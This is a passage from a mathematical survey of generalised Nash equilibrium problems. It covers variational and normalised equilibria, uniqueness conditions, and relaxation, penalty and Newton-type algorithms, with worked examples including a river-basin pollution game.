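λ ≥ 0, g(x) ≤ 0, and λ_k g_k(x) = 0 for each constraint k.

Player i's rows of the first equation are ∇_i θ_i(x) + ∇_i g(x) λ = 0. These are player i's KKT conditions with λ_i = λ, so the players have equal multipliers at every v-GNE. Conversely, if a GNE satisfies all the players' KKT conditions with one common λ, stacking these conditions gives the KKT conditions of the linear problem. These are sufficient for a convex problem, so x solves the VI. A constraint on one player's decision alone causes no difficulty, because its gradient is zero in the other players' rows.

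Replacing θ_i with r_i θ_i throughout the same argument shows that the normalised equilibria for the weights r are the solutions of the VI of F_r over X. Rosen's equilibria are therefore the v-GNEs of the same game with rescaled costs.

### The two-player game again

The resource game has equilibria (α, 1 − α) for α between 1/2 and 1, and the pseudogradient at each is F = (2α − 2, 1 − 2α).

The QVI compares such a point only with decisions in which neither player takes more, because each player's rival already has the rest. It holds when neither component of F is positive, which gives the whole segment. The VI also allows one player to take more if the other takes correspondingly less. If a small amount t moves from player 2 to player 1, F(x)·(y − x) = t(4α − 3). Moving it the other way reverses the sign, so both products can be non-negative only if α = 3/4. The only v-GNE is therefore (3/4,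 1/4), where both multipliers are 1/2.

For general weights, recall that λ1 = 2 − 2α and λ2 = 2α − 1. Rosen's condition is then r1(2 − 2α) = r2(2α − 1), and solving for α gives

α = (2r1 + r2)/(2r1 + 2r2).

| Weights (r1, r2) | Normalised equilibrium | λ1 | λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (5/6, 1/6) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 2) | (2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 100) | (0.505, 0.495) | 0.990 | 0.010 |

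Raising a player's weight gives that player more of the resource. As r1/r2 runs from zero to infinity, α takes every value strictly between 1/2 and 1, so varying the weights is one way to search the set of equilibria.

The two endpoints are missing because no positive weights can make r1λ1 equal to r2λ2 there. At (1/2, 1/2), player 2's cost is at its unconstrained minimum, so λ2 = 0 while λ1 = 1, and at (1, 0) the players are reversed. Shikhman gives this as one of two reasons why a GNE may not be normalised for any weights. The other is that a player's KKT conditions can fail at an equilibrium because the slice of X available to that player is too irregular, even though X itself satisfies Slater's condition. Both problems persist when the cost and constraint functions change slightly.

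The formula also shows that rescaling one player's cost can move the v-GNE. Suppose player 2's cost becomes 2(x2 − 1/2)². Player 2 still ranks its options in the same order, so its best responses and the set of equilibria don't change. But its multiplier at (α, 1 − α) doubles to 4α − 2, and setting this equal to 2 − 2α gives α = 2/3, so the v-GNE moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3). If the costs are sums of money and player 2 reports its cost in cents while player 1 uses dollars, the v-GNE is close to (1/2, 1/2).

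Hall and colleagues find the same effect in their game with two identical cars. Each car receives half the power at the v-GNE, but tripling the first car's cost function moves the v-GNE to about (0.659, 0.341) without changing the set of GNEs. In a general GNE each player has its own multiplier, which can be rescaled along with its cost. A common multiplier can be rescaled this way only if every player's cost is rescaled by the same factor. The v-GNE therefore depends on how the players' costs compare, although the definition of a GNE does not. This dependence is central to the dispute over whether equal multipliers are fair.

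Rosen also described how players might move when they are not at an equilibrium. In his differential equations, each player changes its decision in the direction that lowers its own cost, at a speed proportional to its weight, and a correction keeps the joint decision inside X. Once the two players in the example have used up the resource, this gives

dα/dt = r1(1 − α) − r2(α − 1/2),

which is zero only at the normalised equilibrium. Rosen proved that under his uniqueness condition the process converges to this equilibrium from any starting point. It is less convincing as a description of selfish behaviour. At (1/2, 1/2), which is a GNE, player 2 has what it wants and player 1 has no feasible way to gain. The equations nevertheless move the players away from this point, because the correction makes player 2 give up part of its share when player 1 pushes for more.

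### Why the equilibria form a continuum

The equilibria of the resource game form a segment because two of its KKT equations coincide when the limit binds. Facchinei and Kanzow trace the continuum in other jointly convex games to the same repetition, which shows up in the Jacobian of the KKT system. To write the whole system as equations, they use the fact that, for two numbers a and b, min{a, b} = 0 holds exactly when both are non-negative and at least one is zero. The conditions on a constraint g_k and player i's multiplier for it therefore become

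min{−g_k(x), λ_i,k} = 0.

There is one such equation for each player and each shared constraint. If the constraint binds and player i's multiplier is positive, the minimum near the solution is simply −g_k(x), which does not involve i. Players with positive multipliers for the same binding constraint therefore contribute identical rows to the Jacobian. In the resource game, with the unknowns in the order x1, x2, λ1, λ2, the Jacobian of the system at an interior point of the segment is

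| | x1 | x2 | λ1 | λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2's gradient | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit, for player 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit, for player 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so the matrix is singular. Dropping the repeated equation leaves three independent ones, so the implicit function theorem gives a curve of solutions through the point. Its direction is (1, −1, −2, 2), which the Jacobian maps to zero. A singular Jacobian alone would not prove that there are other solutions nearby, since the equation x² = 0 has a singular derivative at its only solution.

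Shikhman shows that in a typical game with N players, if m shared constraints bind at an equilibrium, the equilibria near it, together with their multipliers, form a set of dimension (N − 1)m. This dimension is 1 in the resource game and would be 27 for ten players who share three binding limits. "Typical" means that the property holds for almost all smooth cost and constraint functions, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can remove any exception. Rosen's condition adds N − 1 equations for each binding shared constraint, which makes the number of equations equal to the number of unknowns.

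### When the variational equilibrium is unique

The standard conditions for uniqueness concern the pseudogradient F. A game is monotone if

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y in X.

It is strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for all x and y in X.

With a single player, these conditions mean that the player's cost is convex, strictly convex and strongly convex, respectively. Rosen's diagonal strict concavity is strict monotonicity of F_r, so his argument shows that a strictly monotone game has at most one v-GNE. If F is continuous, at least one v-GNE exists when X is bounded, and exactly one exists when the game is strongly monotone, even if X is unbounded. In the resource game, F(x) − F(y) = 2(x − y), so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 2.

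A game can have convex costs without being monotone. Suppose two players have the costs x1²/2 + a·x1x2 and x2²/2 + b·x1x2. Each cost is strongly convex in the player's own decision for any a and b, but the game is monotone on the whole plane only if a + b lies between −2 and 2. Facchinei and Kanzow explain that monotonicity roughly requires each player to have more influence on its own objective than its rivals do. They expect this to hold in some applications but consider it a very strong requirement in general.

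Monotonicity also depends on the weights. With a = 2 and b = −2, the game is strongly monotone for equal weights, but F_r is not even monotone for r = (1, 4). Uniqueness of the v-GNE therefore does not imply that the normalised equilibrium is unique for other weights, so one has to check Rosen's condition for each r.

A game that is monotone but not strictly monotone can have many v-GNEs. In an example from Shikhman, two players minimise the costs −x1 and −x2, subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ 0. The pseudogradient is the constant vector (−1, −1), so solving the VI means maximising x1 + x2. Every point on the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) does this, so requiring equal multipliers does not select among them. With unequal weights, the only solution is (1, 0) if player 1 has the larger weight and (1/2, 1/2) if player 2 does.

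In another case, where all players have the same convex cost function, the v-GNEs are the minimisers of that function over X, and there may be many of them (Matsuo, Kume and Yamada, *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, 2025).

They also recall that the set of v-GNEs is closed and convex whenever F is continuous and monotone. This follows from a second way of writing the VI, in which F is evaluated at y instead of x:

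F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

If x solves the original VI, monotonicity gives F(y)·(y − x) ≥ F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0. For the converse, let z be any point in X and let y = x + t(z − x) with 0 < t < 1. Dividing the new inequality by t and letting t go to zero gives F(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0. For each fixed y, the new inequality is linear in x and defines a half-space. The solution set is the intersection of X with these half-spaces, so it is convex. Minimising a convex selection function over the v-GNEs is therefore a convex problem, although the set usually has no explicit description. The full set of GNEs need not be convex and can have kinks.

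Small changes to the players' costs eliminate multiple v-GNEs much more easily than multiple GNEs. Adding ε‖x_i‖² to each player's cost, for any ε > 0, however small, makes any monotone game strongly monotone and leaves a single v-GNE. In Shikhman's example, adding εx1²/2 to player 1's cost and εx2² to player 2's leaves only (2/3, 1/3), while adding equal terms would leave only (1/2, 1/2). Shikhman proves more generally that in a typical game every normalised equilibrium for fixed weights is isolated from the others. But engineering models are often not typical in this sense. For instance, if a car's cost depends only on the total charge it receives overnight, that cost is the same whether it charges at one o'clock or at two. Many schedules can then be v-GNEs, even though they put very different loads on the grid.

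## Algorithms built on best responses (1994 to 2009)

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to let the players re-optimise against one another's current decisions until no player wants to change. In the Jacobi method, all players choose their best responses at the same time. In the Gauss–Seidel method, they take turns, and each player responds to the choices already made in the current round. Both methods are named after methods for solving linear equations. Facchinei and Kanzow describe them as the most popular methods among practitioners, because they are easy to program and each step involves only one player's optimisation problem.

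### Moving together and moving in turn

In the two-player resource game, suppose the Jacobi method starts at (0, 0). Player 1 takes the whole unit it wants and player 2 takes the half it wants, which gives (1, 1/2) and exceeds the limit. Each then responds to the other's use, so player 1 cuts back to 1/2 and player 2 to 0, leaving half the resource idle. They then return to (1, 1/2), and the method alternates between these two points forever. It also alternates between two points from any start with x1 between 1/2 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1/2, unless the start is an equilibrium, because one step leads to (1 − x2, 1 − x1) and the next leads back.

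The Gauss–Seidel method does settle in this game. If player 1 moves first, its own starting value is irrelevant and the result depends only on what player 2 holds at the start:

| Starting x2 | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.8 | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Any equilibrium on the segment can be the outcome, and the starting point decides which.

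There is little general theory about when these methods converge. In an ordinary Nash game, if the whole sequence of decisions converges, its limit is an equilibrium, but the limit of a subsequence may not be. In the Jacobi run above, for example, every second decision is (1, 1/2), which is infeasible and so cannot be an equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow report that conditions ensuring convergence of the whole sequence are usually unknown or extremely restrictive, and that generalised games need further conditions on the constraints. They regard both methods as "at most, good and simple heuristics".

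Even strong monotonicity does not guarantee that Gauss–Seidel best responses converge. The game from the previous section, with costs x1²/2 + 2x1x2 and x2²/2 − 2x1x2 and no constraints, is strongly monotone, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). The best responses are x1 = −2x2 and x2 = 2x1, so each Gauss–Seidel round multiplies x2 by −4. Starting from x2 = 1, it becomes −4, then 16, then −64.

A proximal term makes the players more cautious. Player i minimises

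θ_i(x_i, x_-i) + τ‖x_i − x_i^k‖²,

where x_i^k is its current decision and τ is positive, so a large change is expensive. Facchinei and Kanzow describe a convergence result for the Gauss–Seidel method with this term. It applies when no player's cost depends on its rivals' decisions, as in the resource game, and under convexity and some technical assumptions every limit point is then a GNE. Part of the reason is easy to see. A player that moves must lower its own cost by at least τ times the squared length of the move, and in such a game the move leaves the other players' costs unchanged. The total cost therefore falls with every move. If it cannot fall forever, the moves must shrink to zero, which rules out cycles.

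The result still depends on the order of moves when the proximal term is included. With τ = 1, the resource game started at (0, 0) ends at (3/4, 1/4) if player 1 moves first and at (5/8, 3/8) if player 2 does. Without the term, the results were (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), respectively. Smaller steps reduce the first mover's advantage but don't eliminate it.

### The Nikaido–Isoda function

A different approach is to measure how far a joint decision is from equilibrium and then reduce that number. Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced a suitable function in 1955, in work that extended Nash's existence theorem. For joint decisions x and y, it is

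Ψ(x, y) = Σ [θ_i(x_i, x_-i) − θ_i(y_i, x_-i)].

Each term is the amount player i would save by switching from x_i to y_i while its rivals stay at x. The function adds up these unilateral savings.

Let G(x) be the largest value of Ψ(x, y) over all y in X(x), the set of combinations in which each player's choice is feasible given its rivals' current decisions. For any feasible x, G(x) cannot be negative, because the players can all keep their current decisions. Each player's choice in X(x) is independent of the others, so G(x) is the sum of what each player could gain from its best response. It is zero exactly when no player can gain, that is, when x is a GNE.

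At (0.6, 0.2) in the resource game, player 1 could move to 0.8 and cut its cost from 0.16 to 0.04. Player 2 could move to 0.4 and cut its cost from 0.09 to 0.01. Hence G = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. This distance is in units of cost and does not directly measure how far the players would have to move.

For jointly convex games, a second version, V(x), maximises Ψ(x, y) over y in the common feasible set X instead. It is zero exactly at the v-GNEs. At the equilibrium (0.6, 0.4), G is zero but V is 0.045, because moving to (3/4, 1/4) would reduce the sum of the two costs from 0.17 to 0.125. More generally, V = 2(α − 3/4)² at the equilibrium (α, 1 − α).

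Neither measure is always the larger. At (0, 0), G is 1.25, since each player can separately take all it wants, while V is only 1.125, since the changes must fit within the limit together. (Facchinei and Kanzow state that V is never smaller than G, but this point is a counterexample.)

### The relaxation method

Stanislav Uryasev and Reuven Rubinstein published an algorithm based on V in 1994. It has four steps:

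1. Choose a starting point x^0 in X and set k = 0.
2. Find Z(x^k), the joint decision y in X that maximises Ψ(x^k, y).
3. Stop if the maximum is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise set x^(k+1) = (1 − t_k)x^k + t_k Z(x^k), with 0 < t_k ≤ 1, and return to step 2.

Since X is convex, every average of x^k and Z(x^k) is feasible. The step sizes t_k must tend to zero. Their sum must be infinite, because otherwise the method could stall before it reaches an equilibrium.

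If there are no shared constraints, Z(x) consists of the players' separate best responses and the algorithm is a damped Jacobi method. Without damping, the method can diverge. In the game above with best responses −2x2 and 2x1, a full step doubles the distance from the equilibrium. A step of 1/2 still increases it by about 12%, but a step of 1/5 reduces it by about 11%. Any step below 2/5 reduces the distance, and step sizes that tend to zero eventually fall below that value.

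With a shared constraint, Z(x) differs from the players' separate best responses because it chooses all their changes jointly. In the resource game, Z(x) is (3/4, 1/4) for every x, so the method approaches the v-GNE from any starting point, even from another GNE that no player would leave unilaterally. Averaging alone does not ensure this. If the players start at (0, 0) and repeatedly move halfway towards their separate best responses, they go to (1/2, 1/4) and then to (5/8, 3/8), where they stop. Computing Z(x) requires knowing every player's cost function and solving one optimisation problem in all the players' variables.

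The convergence theorem requires X to be bounded and Z(x) to be unique and continuous in x. It also imposes a curvature condition on Ψ. For twice differentiable costs, this condition holds if a matrix built from the second derivatives of Ψ is positive definite. That matrix equals the Jacobian of F plus its transpose, so this is Rosen's uniqueness test with equal weights. Facchinei and Kanzow therefore see little theoretical advantage in the relaxation method over methods that solve the VI directly, some of which are much simpler. However, the relaxation method can handle costs that have no gradient.

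Step size strongly affects the speed of convergence in practice. In the resource game, the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … satisfies the theorem but needs 99 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the v-GNE, while a constant step of 1/2 needs seven. Berridge and Krawczyk, in *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, found that a constant step of 1/2 converged quickly in most of their experiments, and suggested treating it as the first part of a sequence that shrinks later. Krawczyk and Uryasev (2000), in *Relaxation algorithms to find Nash equilibria with economic applications*, proved convergence for a rule that chooses the step that minimises V at the next point. This rule needs fewer iterations, but each one takes more computation because evaluating V for each trial step requires another constrained optimisation.

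### Turning the search into smooth minimisation

Since V is zero only at v-GNEs and positive elsewhere in X, one could also hand it to a standard minimisation program. The difficulty is that V may have kinks. If a player's cost is linear, for instance, several choices of y may attain the maximum, and V need not have a gradient there. Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006), in *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions*, remove this problem by subtracting a quadratic term:

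Ψ_α(x, y) = Ψ(x, y) − (α/2)‖x − y‖², with α > 0.

Let V_α(x) be the maximum of Ψ_α(x, y) over y in X. The quadratic term makes the maximiser y_α(x) unique, and V_α is continuously differentiable if the costs are.

The quadratic term does not create false equilibria. Suppose x is feasible and Ψ(x, y) > 0 for some y in X. Because the costs are convex, moving a fraction s of the way from x to y saves at least s·Ψ(x, y), while the quadratic term subtracts (α/2)s²‖x − y‖². For small s > 0 the saving is larger, so V_α(x) is also positive.

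Regularisation does not smooth G in the same way, because the set X(x) changes with x. In an example from von Heusinger and Kanzow, player 1 maximises x1 subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and 2x1 + 4x2 ≤ 3. The largest feasible x1 is the smaller of 1 − x2 and 3/2 − 2x2, which has a kink at x2 = 1/2, above which the second constraint binds. A function that detects every GNE therefore tends to be harder to minimise than one that detects only v-GNEs.

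Minimising V_α still requires x to stay in X, because V_α can be negative outside it. At the infeasible point (1, 1/2) in the resource game, both players have zero cost and any feasible change would make matters worse. Von Heusinger and Kanzow lift this restriction by taking the difference of two regularised functions,

V_αβ(x) = V_α(x) − V_β(x), with 0 < α < β.

To see why it works, compare the two maximisation problems at y_β(x), the solution of the second. The same y gives the first problem a value that is higher by (β − α)/2 times ‖x − y_β(x)‖², so

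V_αβ(x) ≥ ((β − α)/2)‖x − y_β(x)‖² ≥ 0 for every x, feasible or not.

If V_αβ(x) is zero, then x = y_β(x). It follows that x is in X and V_β(x) is zero, so x is a v-GNE. Conversely, V_αβ is zero at every v-GNE. Finding a v-GNE is now a smooth, unconstrained minimisation problem, although each evaluation of V_αβ requires solving two constrained problems.

Minimisation programs usually guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and such a point might not be a global minimum. Von Heusinger and Kanzow prove that every stationary point is a v-GNE under a condition similar to strict monotonicity. For quadratic costs, a positive definite Jacobian of F is sufficient.

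*Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008) applies the same idea to the relaxation method. The method moves from x towards y_α(x), trying progressively shorter steps and accepting the first that lowers V_α by enough. This gives a definite rule for the step size, and X no longer has to be bounded.

Some researchers accepted non-smooth functions in order to keep all the GNEs, not only the v-GNEs. Panicucci, Pappalardo and Passacantando (2009), in *On Solving Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems via Optimization*, minimise a regularised function whose global minima are the GNEs, using a derivative-free descent method that they prove converges. Dreves and Kanzow (2009) developed two non-smooth reformulations for jointly convex games, one constrained and one unconstrained. Finding a global minimum gives a GNE, but these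 methods do not favour one GNE over another.

### The river-basin pollution game

Krawczyk and Uryasev tested the relaxation method on a game in which three firms along a river, such as paper mills, share two pollution limits. Krawczyk (2006), in *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems*, gives the data in full. Firm j chooses its output x_j and earns the profit

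[3 − 0.01(x1 + x2 + x3)]x_j − (c_1j + c_2j x_j)x_j.

The first term is revenue, with a market price that falls as total output rises, and the second is production cost. Each unit of output releases e_j units of pollutant. The coefficients δ_j1 and δ_j2 describe how much of the pollutant reaches two monitoring stations after transport and decay.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost coefficient c_1j | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
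| Cost coefficient c_2j | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Pollutant per unit of output, e_j | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Transport to station 1, δ_j1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Transport to station 2, δ_j2 | 4.583 | 6.250 | 3.750 |

The reading at each station, Σ δ_jl e_j x_j, must not exceed 100. At station 1 the constraint is 3.25x1 + 1.25x2 + 4.125x3 ≤ 100, so a unit of output from firm 3 adds more than three times as much to the reading as a unit from firm 2.

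With a constant step of 1/2 and a start at zero output, Berridge and Krawczyk's program produced these iterates:

| Iteration | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.68 | 8.59 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 14.85 | 12.62 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 20.03 | 15.73 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 21.07 | 16.03 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 21.14 | 16.03 | 2.73 |

The firms' profits at the v-GNE are 48.41, 26.92 and 6.61. The level at station 1 equals its limit, and the level at station 2 is 81.17. Without the limits, the firms would produce 55.35, 14.91 and 53.68, and the level at station 1 would be about 420. The limits greatly reduce the profits of firms 1 and 3 but double firm 2's profit, because its rivals produce less, which raises the market price.

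Von Heusinger and Kanzow solved the same game by minimising V_αβ. They needed 18 iterations, compared with 34 for their version of the relaxation method. Each of their iterations solves two constrained problems instead of one, so the total work was about the same. The reduction in iterations was larger on other examples, from 20 to 3 for the two-player resource game and from 40 to 13 for an electricity market with six variables. The two methods used different stopping rules, so the comparison is only approximate.

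### Multipliers as pollution charges

The multiplier at station 1 is 0.5744 for every firm, and at station 2 it is zero. (Berridge and Krawczyk print 0.5774, but the firms' optimality conditions give 0.5744.) Krawczyk proposes using the multiplier as a charge, so that every firm pays 0.5744 for each unit by which the total reading at station 1 exceeds 100, whoever caused the excess. At the v-GNE, an extra unit of output would earn firm 1 about 1.87, but it would raise the reading by 3.25 and cost the firm 3.25 × 0.5744, which is also about 1.87. The gain and the charge are equal for the other two firms as well. No firm gains by exceeding the limit, so the charge is never paid, and the regulator only has to observe the reading at the station.

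Even when the equilibrium is unique for the chosen weights, the regulator cannot be certain how firms will react to such a charge, although Krawczyk argues otherwise. The charge discourages a violation at any GNE where no firm's own multiplier is above 0.5744, and the v-GNE is not the only such equilibrium. At outputs of about (20.7, 19.0, 2.18), station 1 again reads 100 and the multipliers are about 0.572, 0.297 and 0.574. No firm wants to produce more and pay the charge, or to produce less, so this is also an equilibrium of the game with charges. A higher rate would allow still more equilibria.

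The cause is the threshold at 100. If the firms also received 0.5744 for each unit the reading fell below the limit, they would face the same incentive above and below it. The game would then be strongly monotone without any shared constraint, and the v-GNE would be its only equilibrium. Payments at that equilibrium would still be zero.

Krawczyk also calculates what a planner would choose to maximise total profit under the same limits. The solution is (24.63, 14.66, 0.40), with a total profit of 82.21 compared with 81.94 at the v-GNE. Firm 3, which has high costs and pollutes heavily, almost stops producing. This plan is also a GNE. It is the normalised equilibrium for weights of about 1.001, 0.778 and 0.918, so a regulator could support it by setting a different charge for each firm. But Krawczyk obtained the weights by solving the planner's problem first. The relaxation method with equal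 weights would not have found this equilibrium, or shown that one with a higher total profit existed.

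## Penalty and Newton-type algorithms (2005 onwards)

The relaxation method and the function V need a common feasible set, so they don't apply to games like the broadband model, where every player has its own constraint. From 2005 onwards, researchers developed two families of algorithms for this general case. Penalty methods replace the difficult constraints with penalty terms in the players' objectives, and Newton-type methods solve the game's KKT conditions as a system of equations.

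### Turning constraints into costs

A penalty method drops the constraints that involve rivals and instead adds a penalty for violating them to each player's cost function. The players' feasible sets then no longer depend on their rivals, so the problem becomes an ordinary Nash game. Krawczyk's pollution charge has the same form, but the penalty here is only a computational device.

Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima started this line of work in 2005, in *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*. Their method solves an infinite sequence of penalised games with differentiable costs. A simple smooth penalty shows why one such game is not enough. In the two-player resource game, add (ρ/2)·max{0, x1 + x2 − 1}² to both costs. The penalised game has one equilibrium, which exceeds the limit by 1/(2(1 + ρ)):

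| ρ | x1 | x2 | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.775 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.7525 | 0.2525 | 0.005 |

No finite ρ removes the excess. A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a tiny violation costs almost nothing.

Facchinei and Kanzow (2009), in *Penalty Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, penalise the violation itself instead of its square. Player i minimises

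θ_i(x) + ρ_i ‖max{0, g_i(x)}‖_γ,

where ‖v‖_γ = (Σ|v_k|^γ)^(1/γ) and 1 < γ < ∞. With a single constraint this is ρ_i times the excess. The slope is now ρ_i all the way down to the limit, so a finite penalty can be enough. In exchange, the cost has a kink at the limit.

In the resource game, when both players have the same penalty ρ below 1/2, the only equilibrium of the penalised game is (1 − ρ/2, 1/2 − ρ/2), where total use still exceeds the limit. When ρ is at least 1/2, the equilibria are the GNEs at which neither player's multiplier exceeds ρ, as with Krawczyk's charge. At ρ = 1/2 the only one is (3/4, 1/4). At ρ = 0.8 they are the points (α, 1 − α) with α between 0.6 and 0.9, and from ρ = 1 they make up the whole segment.

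More generally, any feasible equilibrium of the penalised game is a GNE, because the penalty is zero for every move that the original constraints allow. The remaining problem is to make the penalties large enough without knowing the multipliers in advance. Facchinei and Kanzow's algorithm does this as it goes along:

1. Stop if the current point x is a GNE.
2. For each player whose constraints x violates, double ρ_i if ‖∇_i θ_i(x)‖ > c_i ρ_i ‖∇_i ‖max{0, g_i(x)}‖_γ‖, where c_i is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
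3. Take one step of any method that can solve the penalised game for fixed penalties, and return to step 1.

At an infeasible equilibrium of the penalised game, the gradients of a player's cost and penalty cancel. The test in step 2 raises the penalty before the iterates can settle at such a point. If the resource game starts with ρ = 0.2 and step 3 solves each penalised game fully, the excess is initially 0.3. Doubling ρ to 0.4 reduces the excess to 0.1, and doubling it again to 0.8 removes it.

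If the penalties stop rising, every limit point of the iterates is a GNE. They might not stop, for instance if the rivals' decisions leave a player with no feasible choice. Facchinei and Kanzow prove that they do stop if the iterates stay bounded and the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition (EMFCQ) holds at every limit point. This condition requires each player to have a direction in its own decision that reduces all of its binding or violated constraints at once. It can fail even in a simple game where two players share the constraint x1² + x2² ≤ 1, because at (1, 0) a small move by player 2 has no first-order effect on the constraint. For jointly convex games, Facchinei and Kanzow therefore use a different rule, which raises all the penalties together and only when every player meets the test. Under this rule, linear constraints or Slater's condition suffice in place of the EMFCQ.

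### Results on the test set

Facchinei and Kanzow ran their algorithm 44 times on a collection of general and jointly convex games, and published the problems in full. Most of the general games were new, because hardly anyone had reported numerical results for such games. The program slightly smooths the kinks in the penalty function and reduces the smoothing as it runs. It also multiplies the penalty parameters by 10 instead of doubling them.

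It solved 41 of the 44 runs. In the three failures, all on general games, the iterates grew without bound, but other starting points worked for the same games. The largest problem, with 48 players and 576 variables, took 1,392 steps of the equation solver. A smaller game, with 37 players and 222 variables, took 14,637 steps, so size was not the main source of difficulty.

A game with two players and three variables shows a typical run. The first round moved from a feasible start to a point that violated the constraints by 31.6. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cut the violation to 0.065, and at a penalty of 100 the iterates approached the equilibrium (0, 11, 8). They were within about 0.003 of it by the third round. The program needed six more rounds to meet its accuracy target because the penalised costs become harder to handle as the smoothing shrinks.

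### The KKT conditions as equations

Newton-type methods work with the multipliers directly. The difficulty is that the KKT conditions contain inequalities, while Newton's method solves equations. As before, setting min{a, b} to zero can replace the inequalities. The minimum is one example of a complementarity function, which is any function φ_c for which φ_c(a, b) = 0 exactly when a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. Another is the Fischer–Burmeister function,

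φ_c(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b.

If this is zero, then a + b equals a square root, so it cannot be negative, and squaring both sides gives ab = 0. Setting a to each multiplier and b to −g for its constraint turns the KKT system into equations H(x, λ) = 0, with one equation for each decision variable and one for each multiplier.

One way to solve the system is to minimise Θ = ½‖H‖², which is zero only at solutions. If H uses the Fischer–Burmeister function, Θ is smooth even though H has kinks, so standard software can minimise it. But the software may stop at a point where the gradient of Θ is zero and Θ is not. *Globally Convergent Algorithms for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dreves, 2011) gives a small example. Player 1 minimises x1 subject to x1² + x2 ≤ 1, and player 2 minimises x2²/2. The only GNE is (−1, 0), with multiplier 1/2. At (0, 0) with multiplier 0, the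 gradient of Θ is zero but Θ = 1/2, and player 1 could still do better by reducing x1.

### When solutions are not isolated

Newton's method replaces H with its linear approximation at the current point z = (x, λ) and solves

H(z) + J(z)d = 0

for the step d, where J is the Jacobian. It converges very quickly near a solution with a non-singular Jacobian. In a GNE problem, J is usually singular when a shared constraint binds for several players, and the linear system may then have no solution or infinitely many.

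The Levenberg–Marquardt method always gives a unique step. It chooses d to minimise

‖H(z) + J(z)d‖² + μ‖d‖², with μ = ‖H(z)‖.

The second term favours short steps, and its weight shrinks as z approaches a solution. For example, suppose the resource game starts at x = (0.7, 0.5) with multipliers (0.6, 0), and the complementarity function is the minimum. The Newton equations have infinitely many solutions here. Three Levenberg–Marquardt steps reduce the excess over the limit from 0.2 to 0.045, 0.006 and then 0.00015, and the iterates converge to (0.6, 0.4). Together with the multipliers (0.8, 0.2), this point is the solution closest to the starting point.

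Fast convergence requires an error bound. If Z is the set of all solutions of H(z) = 0 and z* is one of them, there must be positive numbers ω and δ such that

ω · dist(z, Z) ≤ ‖H(z)‖ whenever ‖z − z*‖ ≤ δ.

A small residual must mean that a solution is nearby. The equation x² = 0 fails this test because at x = 0.01 the residual is only 0.0001. The error bound holds for all games with quadratic costs and linear constraints, according to *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems – Recent Advances and Challenges* (Fischer, Herrich and Schönefeld, 2014). Because it measures the distance to the nearest solution rather than to one particular solution, the bound allows for a continuum of equilibria.

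When the complementarity function is the minimum, the convergence theorem also requires strict complementarity, meaning that every player has a positive multiplier for each of its binding constraints. This keeps z away from the kinks, but it excludes the two endpoints of the segment in the resource game, where one multiplier is zero. A reformulation with slack variables w avoids kinks altogether:

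∇_i θ_i(x) + ∇_i g_i(x)λ_i = 0, g_i(x) + w_i = 0, λ_i,k w_i,k = 0, λ_i ≥ 0, w_i ≥ 0.

Fischer and colleagues report an error bound for this system. The bound requires a non-singular matrix of derivatives and, for each binding shared constraint, at least one player with a positive multiplier. Both endpoints of the segment satisfy these conditions.

### The potential reduction method

In 2011 Dreves, Facchinei, Kanzow and Simone Sagratella published an interior-point method for general GNE problems that can start far from a solution, where fast local convergence is of little use. It uses the system with slack variables and keeps every multiplier and slack strictly positive.

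Let H now stand for the equations of this system, m for the total number of constraints, and v for the list of the 2m quantities g_i,k(x) + w_i,k and λ_i,k w_i,k. The method keeps all of these positive as well, and tries to lower the potential

ψ = ζ log ‖H‖² − Σ log v_j, with ζ > m.

The first term rewards progress towards H = 0. The second grows without limit if any single v_j approaches zero while the rest of the system is still far from solved. Each iteration has two parts:

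1. Compute a modified Newton step. An ordinary step would aim to make every v_j zero, but this one aims to make them all equal to a fraction σ of their current average, where 0 ≤ σ < 1.
2. Halve the step until all the required quantities stay positive and ψ falls by enough.

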